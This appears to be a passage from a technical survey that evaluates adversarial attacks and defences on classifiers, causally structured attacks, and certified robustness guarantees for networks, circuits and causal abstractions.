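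### Attacks designed against the defence

Standard attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, for example when the defence makes gradients uninformative. Researchers therefore usually expect two further tests. One is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including one that needs no gradients. The other is an adaptive attack, designed for that defence with full knowledge of how it works. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites AutoAttack, which dates from 2020, and RobustBench, a public benchmark that uses AutoAttack.

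CausalAdv has the best evidence of the three defences. Under AutoAttack, it raised the accuracy of a larger network from 49.6 to 51.6 percent with adversarial training and from 52.5 to 54.1 percent with TRADES. Zhang, Gong and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack by adding their own training objective to PGD. This attack reduced accuracy only from 51.82 to 51.68 percent, whereas running ordinary PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 reduced it to 48.05 percent. The adaptive attack was therefore much weaker than 100-step PGD, but the AutoAttack results suggest that CausalAdv does improve robustness slightly.

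AutoAttack reduced CausalIB's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 28.7 percent, seven points lower than PGD did. The attack that Hua and colleagues call adaptive is a 20-step version of Carlini and Wagner's standard attack, and they describe no changes to target CausalIB. The defence uses random features, so a better test would average the gradient over many random draws before each attack step.

Deep CAMA changes its weights after it receives the attacked images. An adaptive attacker would have to predict this change and choose images that still fool the adapted network. Standard FGSM and PGD do not account for this change, so the gain of 20 to 40 points may not hold against an attacker who knows about the adaptation.

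### Does separating content from style make networks robust?

Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, compared four causal models: CausalAdv, deep CAMA, CaaM and DICE. They trained each model on three image datasets and tested it under seven attack settings. Deep CAMA used its own design and ran without adaptation, while the other three used the same ResNet-18 network. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how independent the content and style signals were inside the model, using a separation score where 1 means full independence.

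This score had a correlation of −0.82 with the percentage points of accuracy a model lost under attack. Ness and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that causal separation helps. But a model with low accuracy before the attack has little to lose. On CIFAR-10, deep CAMA fell from 35.1 to 23.3 percent, a loss of 12 points, while CausalAdv fell from 80.5 to 45.4 percent, a loss of 35 points. Deep CAMA counts as more robust by this measure, although it was right about half as often under attack. The correlation between separation and accuracy under attack was only 0.43, which is not statistically significant.

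The training methods also differed, as CausalAdv and DICE trained on attacked images and CaaM did not. CaaM had the lowest average separation and by far the largest losses, so it contributes much of the correlation. Without it, the correlation for the remaining nine combinations is about −0.48, which is not significant either. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, CausalAdv and DICE had separation scores of 0.90 and 0.20 but almost the same accuracy under attack, at 23.7 and 22.3 percent.

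The 12 results also come from only four models, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence. They justify an experiment that varies the separation within one network while keeping the training attacks and the accuracy on natural images the same. Without one, we cannot tell whether separation causes robustness or merely accompanies other differences between the models.

### When adversarial training favours spurious features

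*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), by Moayeri and colleagues, shows that adversarial training can make even a linear model rely more on spurious features. If adversarial examples came only from spurious features, training against them should reduce that reliance.

A small example shows why. Let

Y = C + U
S = kC + W,

where C is a content feature, S is a spurious feature, k is positive, and U and W are independent Gaussian noise. A linear predictor that trains on natural data ignores S, because C already contains everything that S could reveal about Y. Under attack, however, large weights are a liability. If an attacker can change each feature by 0.1, the predictor C changes by up to 0.1. With k = 2, the predictor S/2 changes by only 0.05, so adversarial training shifts some weight to S even though S is noisier.

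With this kind of limit, adversarial training uses S only if k is greater than 1, so that S varies more strongly with the content than C does. If the limit instead applies to the total length of the change, training uses S for any positive k, because spreading the weight over two features makes the predictor less sensitive. For k = 1, changing the weights from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 reduces the largest effect of an attack of length 0.1 from 0.1 to about 0.07.

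The resulting predictor resists small attacks better, but it fails in a new environment where S has the opposite relation to C. Similarly, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) reports that adversarial training can make networks less robust to natural changes on some datasets of real images. The two kinds of robustness can therefore conflict, and a single defence based on causal features cannot explain this conflict.

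### Attacks that follow the causal graph

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, consider attackers who must respect the causal graph of the data. A loan applicant who reports a higher income, for instance, also changes the ratio of debt to income. Cai and colleagues start from a linear model:

y = ax₁ + u_y
x₂ = bx₃ + cy + u₂,

where x₁ causes y, x₂ is an effect of y, and x₃ is another cause of x₂. If a, b, c and all the noise variances are 1, the best linear predictor of y is

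(x₁ + x₂ − x₃)/2.

Raising x₂ by 1 changes the prediction by 0.5, although y stays the same. Raising x₃ by 1 also raises x₂ by 1, and the two changes cancel in the prediction. An attacker should therefore intervene on the effects of y rather than on the other causes of those effects. Editing x₃ in a data record without updating x₂ can also change the prediction, but the record then violates the equation for x₂.

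Cai and colleagues extend this to nonlinear models by considering the probability of y given all the other variables. This probability depends only on the causes of y, its effects and the other causes of those effects. They prove that intervening on an effect of y changes this probability, so a network that has learned the original probability will be wrong. They also prove that intervening on another cause of that effect leaves the probability unchanged, so the network will still be right.

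For images, they assume that hidden variables, including y, produce the pixels, and they prove only a necessary condition: an intervention can change the probability of y given the image only if it changes the joint distribution of the hidden variables. None of these results depends on linearity, but they assume that the network has learned the right probability everywhere, including for values that were rare in training. The results also do not explain why tiny changes to pixels are enough to change the prediction, because they do not specify how large an intervention has to be.

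The CADE attack computes a counterfactual version of an example with the equation f(x) = Aᵀf(x) + u, which is a linear SCM in the transformed variables f(x), where f is invertible. In one test, a classifier recognised the pendulum's angle in the lamp-and-shadow pictures from the CausalVAE experiments. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled this classifier and the share that also fooled a copy trained against PGD.

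| What the attack changes | Original classifier | Adversarially trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, using PGD | 100% | 0.3% |
| Length of the shadow | 98.6% | 96.3% |
| Position of the shadow | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| Angle of the light | 75.3% | 72.8% |

Adversarial training stopped nearly all the PGD images made for the other classifier but gave almost no protection against changes to the shadow. A defence against small pixel changes therefore does not necessarily protect against interventions on the scene.

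The light is another cause of the shadow, so changing its angle should have been much less effective. But even random changes to the angle fooled the original classifier in 57.7 percent of cases. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a generative model rendered the altered images imperfectly. If so, the results for the shadow may be inflated as well. As the theory predicts, changing another cause of an effect did not increase the prediction error on synthetic numerical data.

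CADE's image experiments relied on known causal graphs. In *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead learn the graph and nonlinear equations from tabular data. Their method, the likelihood-constrained structural attack (LCSA), trains several neural SCMs. When LCSA changes one feature, it adjusts every feature that depends on that one by the average change the models predict. It also limits how improbable the altered record may become under the learned models.

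Zhou and colleagues tested LCSA on five datasets and five kinds of neural network, with two ways of limiting the size of the change. LCSA reduced accuracy at least as much as each of the six rival attacks in 45 of the 50 combinations, although no attack had any effect in four of those 45. On a dataset of web addresses, for example, LCSA reduced one network's accuracy from 93.6 to 2.1 percent, while the best rival reduced it to 11.3 percent. The comparison may favour LCSA because the learned models that guide the attack also define the limit on improbable records.

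Other tests do not have this problem. On synthetic data with known equations, where the variables formed a chain, LCSA reduced accuracy to 13.9 percent and the strongest competing method reduced it further, to 8.3 percent. But the competing method's records violated the true equations by 1.59 on average, compared with 0.14 for LCSA's. On the web addresses, a separate anomaly detector flagged 19.4 percent of LCSA's successful examples and between 32.7 and 85.6 percent of those from the competing methods.

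LCSA can succeed with an incorrect causal graph, so a successful attack is not evidence that the learned graph is right. On another synthetic dataset, Zhou and colleagues removed 40 percent of the learned arrows, and the attack still reduced accuracy to 29.5 percent. The attack also remained effective when they reversed arrows, though the altered records then violated the true equations much more.

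Training on LCSA's examples worked well as a defence. The network whose accuracy on the web addresses had fallen to 2.1 percent now kept 88.9 percent under LCSA and at least 84.2 percent under each rival attack. These figures come from tests, so they are not a certificate of robustness.

### What the graph can support

A style-content graph can support a claim that a network is robust to interventions on style, such as a new background or different lighting, but only with evidence that the network's prediction stays the same when those variables and everything that depends on them change. The graph's arrows alone do not provide this evidence, because a network can learn any function of the image, including one that depends on style.

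Most small pixel changes do not correspond to any change of style. In the two-pixel example, changing the style moves both pixels by the same amount, so a predictor can be perfectly robust to style and still fail when the pixels move in opposite directions. Adding a perturbation E to the causal graph represents the attack but does not limit its effect. A certificate has to bound the network's output for every allowed value of E, which requires the network's equations as well as the causal graph of the data.

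## From a causal graph to a robustness guarantee

A simplified causal graph supports a robustness claim about a network only if someone has bounded the difference between the two on every input that the claim covers. Let f(x) be the network's score for its current answer minus its highest score for any other answer, so the answer stays the same while f is positive. Let g(x) be the same margin in a surrogate, and let S be the set of inputs that an attacker or a new environment could produce. For every x in S,

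f(x) ≥ g(x) − |f(x) − g(x)|.

The network's answer therefore stays the same on all of S if

smallest g(x) in S > largest |f(x) − g(x)| in S.

The left side is easy to compute for a linear surrogate, but the right side depends on the network, so we cannot compute it from the surrogate alone. The bound must also hold for interventions on internal activations if the claim covers them.

### A score, a slope and a bound on curvature

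Suppose the surrogate is the network's own linear approximation at one input. The score there is 0.5, the gradient has length 2, and the network's curvature is at most 10, which means that the slope in any direction changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. A change of size r can lower the surrogate's score by at most 2r. The true score can differ from the surrogate's by at most ½ × 10 × r², so it falls by at most

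2r + 5r².

At r = 0.1, the full bound is 0.25, so the score stays above zero and the decision is certified. At r = 0.2, the decision would appear safe from the linear part alone, which is 0.4, but the full bound is 0.6, more than the starting score of 0.5. The certificate holds up to r ≈ 0.174, whereas the surrogate alone would give 0.25. No larger radius can be proved from these three numbers, because a score of 0.5 − 2t − 5t² at distance t in one direction fits all of them and turns negative just past t ≈ 0.174.

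Singla and Feizi (2020) introduced certificates of this kind in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. They derived a computable upper bound on the curvature of a deep network and added it to the training objective to keep the curvature small. The bound has to hold everywhere within distance r, so measuring the quadratic error term at one point, as corrections to attribution patching do, is not enough. Zhang and Wang do not claim that their smoothness constant is a global bound.

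The method needs smooth activation functions, because the slope of a ReLU network jumps at the boundaries between activation regions. For ReLU networks, researchers can instead compute the exact distance from an input to the nearest change of class under some distance metrics, but *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that this scales poorly. For smooth networks, the exact distance is practically infeasible to compute, so researchers compute lower bounds on it.

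The average error cannot replace the worst-case error in a robustness guarantee. Suppose the surrogate's score is at least 0.3 everywhere in S and its average error is 0.001. Then at most a third of a percent of the inputs can have an error of 0.3 or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. The network's answer is safe for at least 99.6 percent of randomly drawn inputs, but an attacker will look for the others. The faithfulness scores of attribution graphs are also averages, so they don't bound the worst-case error either.

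### Circuits with a proven error

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a worst-case bound for circuits. They take a few images and allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount. A circuit is input-robust if, for every image in this infinite set,

|circuit's score − network's score| ≤ δ,

with all components outside the circuit set to fixed values, usually zero.

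The proof combines the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a region of inputs, then bounds the difference between the circuit's score and the full network's. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the bound.

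Hadad and colleagues compared this with a search that checks the same condition only on the images themselves. The table gives the share of circuits from this ordinary search that were robust over the whole region. The certified circuits were all robust by construction.

| Task | Components in the network | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average size, ordinary and certified | Time per certified circuit |
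|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second. It was a weak baseline because it checked each circuit on only three images, and checking some altered copies of those images too might have caught many of the failures. Still, the certified circuits needed only one to three more components on average.

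Hadad and colleagues' second guarantee covers the values given to components outside the circuit. Setting them to zero is arbitrary, so the bound must also hold for all values these components take on any input in a chosen region. Circuits found by setting the components to zero or to their average values met this condition in 33 to 63 percent of cases. Finding a certified circuit took between 3 and 90 minutes.

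These bounds do not guarantee that a claim about the circuit's answers also holds for the network. In the classification tasks, they limit only the difference in the correct class's score, so the network's score for another class could be much higher than the circuit's. If the bound δ held for every class, the circuit's margin would have to exceed 2δ to guarantee that the network gives the same answer. With δ = 0.2, for example, the circuit could score "cat" at 5.0 and "dog" at 4.7 while the network scores them at 4.8 and 4.9.

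The circuit also doesn't reduce the computation needed for a robustness proof, because the verifier has to process the full network along with the copy. The extra computation produces an explanation with a known error, so someone who only wants to know whether the network's answer can change should verify the network directly.

As with the circuits for "A or B", that explanation may not be unique. In an example by Hadad and colleagues, a network combines its components by exclusive-or and always outputs x₂. A single component that computes x₂ matches the network's output on every input, and so does a pair of components that compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂.

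Removing components one at a time can also leave a circuit larger than necessary. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, removing any one term changes the output for positive x, but removing the first two together does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search avoids this problem if (1) it requires both kinds of robustness, (2) the patching region includes the input region, and (3) every combination of activations from different inputs in the patching region also occurs on a single input in that region. The third condition is hard to meet, and even the "and" network whose hidden units never take the values 0.45 and 0.5 together violates it on its four inputs.

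Verification is also hard to scale. The problem is NP-hard, and the digit classifier has only 10,479 weights, compared with 124 million in the smallest GPT-2.

### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) works with much larger networks because it certifies a different property. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and replacing a few of them can change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* certifies which components would stay in or out of the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples.

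Their method deletes each example with probability p, runs any existing circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component that the algorithm selects with a probability above a threshold τ, excludes one that the algorithm leaves out with a probability above τ, and abstains on all others, which also stay out of the final circuit. The certified number of changes is

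r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For the image networks, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so r = 1. A changed example is missing from 60 percent of the runs, so it can affect at most 40 percent of them. A component selected in more than 95 percent of runs would therefore still be selected in more than 55 percent, a majority. Tolerating more changed examples requires deleting more of the data in each run. The largest radius that Anani and colleagues mention, 59, is possible only if p is at least 0.988, so the dataset must be large enough for the algorithm to work with about 1 percent of it.

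Their theorem states that the method's decision about each certified component stays the same, but the formula guarantees only that the majority vote does. For example, an algorithm might select a component in every run unless one particular photograph is present. If adding that photograph reduced the share of runs that select the component to 60 percent, below the threshold of 95 percent, the method would abstain and drop the component. One change would then have altered the circuit, although r = 1.

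Anani and colleagues tested image networks such as ResNet-101 and the smallest GPT-2. The certificates hold with 99.9 percent confidence, and because stored computations are reused, the total time is only about 2.4 times that of a single run. On ordinary photographs, ResNet-101's certified circuits were about half the size of uncertified ones and were right 95 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent.

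This accuracy doesn't show that the circuits match the network. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits classified 94 percent of images correctly and the full network only 7 percent, so their outputs differed on at least 87 percent of the images. Each circuit is specific to one class and is tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always output its own class would score 100 percent. Anani and colleagues themselves warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model.

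### Abstractions that hold for a range of noise

Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, look for a matrix T that translates the variables of a detailed SCM into those of a simpler one. As in any causal abstraction, matching interventions on the two models should have matching effects. Earlier methods fit T to one noise distribution. Felekis and colleagues minimise the worst error over all noise distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one, much as anchor regression protects a predictor against shifts of limited size. They measure this distance by how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

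They prove that the worst-case error is at most the average, over the interventions, of

(r_h + z + r_ℓ‖T‖)².

Here z is the mismatch between the models on the observed data, r_ℓ and r_h are the limits on the total change in the noise of the detailed and simple models respectively, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a vector. If z = 2, r_ℓ = r_h = 1 and ‖T‖ = 1.5, the error is 4 on the observed data and at most 20.25 after the noise changes within these limits.

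The formula adds each change in the noise to its own variable but does not pass it through later equations. Take X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = 10X₁ + U₂, and let T select X₂. Raising U₁ by 1 raises X₂ by 10, but the bound allows for a change of only 1. The bound therefore covers disturbances added directly to the variables, which is how Felekis and colleagues disturb the data in most of their tests. The bound also limits a total over the samples, so the error on any one input can be much larger than the average.

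Felekis and colleagues argue that the same protection also works against errors in the equations, since such errors look like extra noise. They tested this by fitting T to a linear model with six variables and evaluating it on a version with nonlinear equations. The error was 327 at the best radius, compared with 339 for a method without protection, but it was 500 at the radius their theory recommends. The benefit was much larger on pictures of coloured digits with heavy noise, where the error was 215 at the recommended radius and 48 at the best one, compared with 471 for the best rival method.

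The guarantee covers an error in the equations only if the radius is large enough to contain it, which would need a separate proof. Protection also reduces accuracy somewhat when nothing shifts, at least in the linear tests. The radius needed to cover the true noise distribution shrinks slowly with more data. With six variables, halving it takes 64 times as many samples. The method assumes that both causal graphs and the matching of interventions are known, and that the translation is linear. The experiments relate small SCMs and image data to simpler descriptions, and none certifies an abstraction of a trained network's internal computation.

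### Verifying the network with a causal model of its inputs

None of these approximations is needed if the causal model describes only the inputs and a verifier analyses the network itself. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) do this for Boolean inputs in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*.

In their example, a network estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. Five facts about the applicant form an SCM. For instance, negative cash flow tends to lead to unsecured debt unless there is a guarantor. The network estimates one applicant's risk at 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high. An actual cause is a minimal set of facts whose change would reverse the decision, possibly with some other facts held at their actual values. High expenses are a cause, because changing them alone lowers the risk to 0.41. Negative cash flow is also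 a cause, but only if unsecured debt is held at its actual value, because changing the cash flow would otherwise change the debt too.

The method avoids trying every combination by leaving some choices open and computing the range of values that each fact could take. It replaces the logical equations with formulas that also work for ranges, such as a + b − 2ab for exclusive-or. It passes the ranges through the SCM and then through the unmodified network. If every possible output leads to the same decision, one calculation is enough for all the combinations. Otherwise, the method fixes one more choice and repeats the calculation.

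Strobel and colleagues prove that this method finds all causes and nothing else. It solved every test with up to 28 variables within three minutes, although 28 variables allow about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations. A third of the tests with 30 variables timed out, as did all tests with 34. Running time depends more on the number of variables than on the size of the network, and it barely changed when the network grew from 96 to 8,160 ReLUs.

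The same search can certify robustness. Strobel and colleagues counted an output as changed if it moved by more than 0.3, and 18.3 percent of the completed tests found no cause. Because the search is complete, no intervention on any combination of the inputs could have changed the output by more than 0.3 in those cases. Each of these results is an exact guarantee for one individual, provided the SCM is right.

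Leaving out the SCM changes which causes are reported. For a network that selects households in a US food assistance programme for review, treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9 percent of the reported causes were spurious under the SCM.

The restriction to true-or-false inputs is serious, because an input like "high income" doesn't show how much the income would have to change. With continuous inputs, a verifier can still bound the output over a range, but there is no longer a finite list of interventions to search. Researchers would have to specify which interventions they allow and what counts as a smallest cause. A robustness claim needs only a bound over the allowed interventions, so it may be easier to extend to continuous inputs than the full list of causes.

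### Guarantees over several causal graphs

Several causal graphs may fit the same observational data. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) studies what to recommend to people whom a model has rejected. In its example, one cannot tell from the data whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce debt or the debt prevents saving. The easiest way to get approved under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs.

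The stricter method looks for the least demanding action that works under every graph compatible with the data. Such an action is less likely to exist when there are more graphs. In a study based on loan data where applicants could not change their savings directly, the method found an action for 200 of 1,000 applicants when there were four candidate graphs, but for only 19 when there were eight. The relaxed version therefore lets an action fail under some graphs.

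Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 20 variables in a chain, which gives 20 possible graphs.

| Requirement | People offered an action | Actions that worked under the true model |
|---|---|---|
| Works under all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| Works under at least 16 of the 20 | 436 | 184 |

The relaxed method appeared to help more people but actually helped fewer, because the true graph could be among the four under which an action may fail. All 436 of its actions passed a second check with fresh samples from the fitted models, so passing that check is weak evidence that an action will work in the real world.

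The stricter method's actions failed in 90 cases even though the true graph was always among the candidates. Li and colleagues had estimated the equations from only 128 observations, and their check relies on random samples. Only 229 of the 341 actions passed the second check, probably because searching for the least demanding action that passes tends to select actions that passed by luck. A real guarantee would have to bound the errors in the equations as well as cover the candidate graphs. The true graph would also have to be among those candidates, which hidden common causes can prevent.

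### Assumptions and the claims they support

| What has been established or assumed | Permitted claim | Typical overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| A linear surrogate has a small average error | It predicts the network well on most inputs of the same kind | The network is robust wherever the surrogate is |
| The surrogate's margin exceeds its worst-case error over a set of inputs | The network's answer cannot change within that set | The answer is also safe for larger changes |
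| A verifier has bounded the gap between a circuit and the network | The circuit reproduces the bounded score to within δ over the stated set | The circuit is the only mechanism, or the network itself is robust |
| A circuit's components keep their majority after up to r changes to the examples | The selection of components is stable in that sense | The circuit behaves like the network |
| An abstraction has a bounded error over a set of noise distributions | The average error stays below the bound for the disturbances the formula covers | The abstraction is right for every input, or with any equations |
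| The SCM of the inputs is correct, and an exact search finds no cause | No intervention in that SCM changes this individual's decision | No real change to the person's situation could affect the decision |
| An action passes under every candidate graph | It works if the list contains the true graph and the fitted equations are accurate enough | It will work for the person who follows it |
| The data follow a linear SCM, and shifts are additive and limited in size | The predictor's mean squared error stays below the bound | The predictor also resists adversarial examples |
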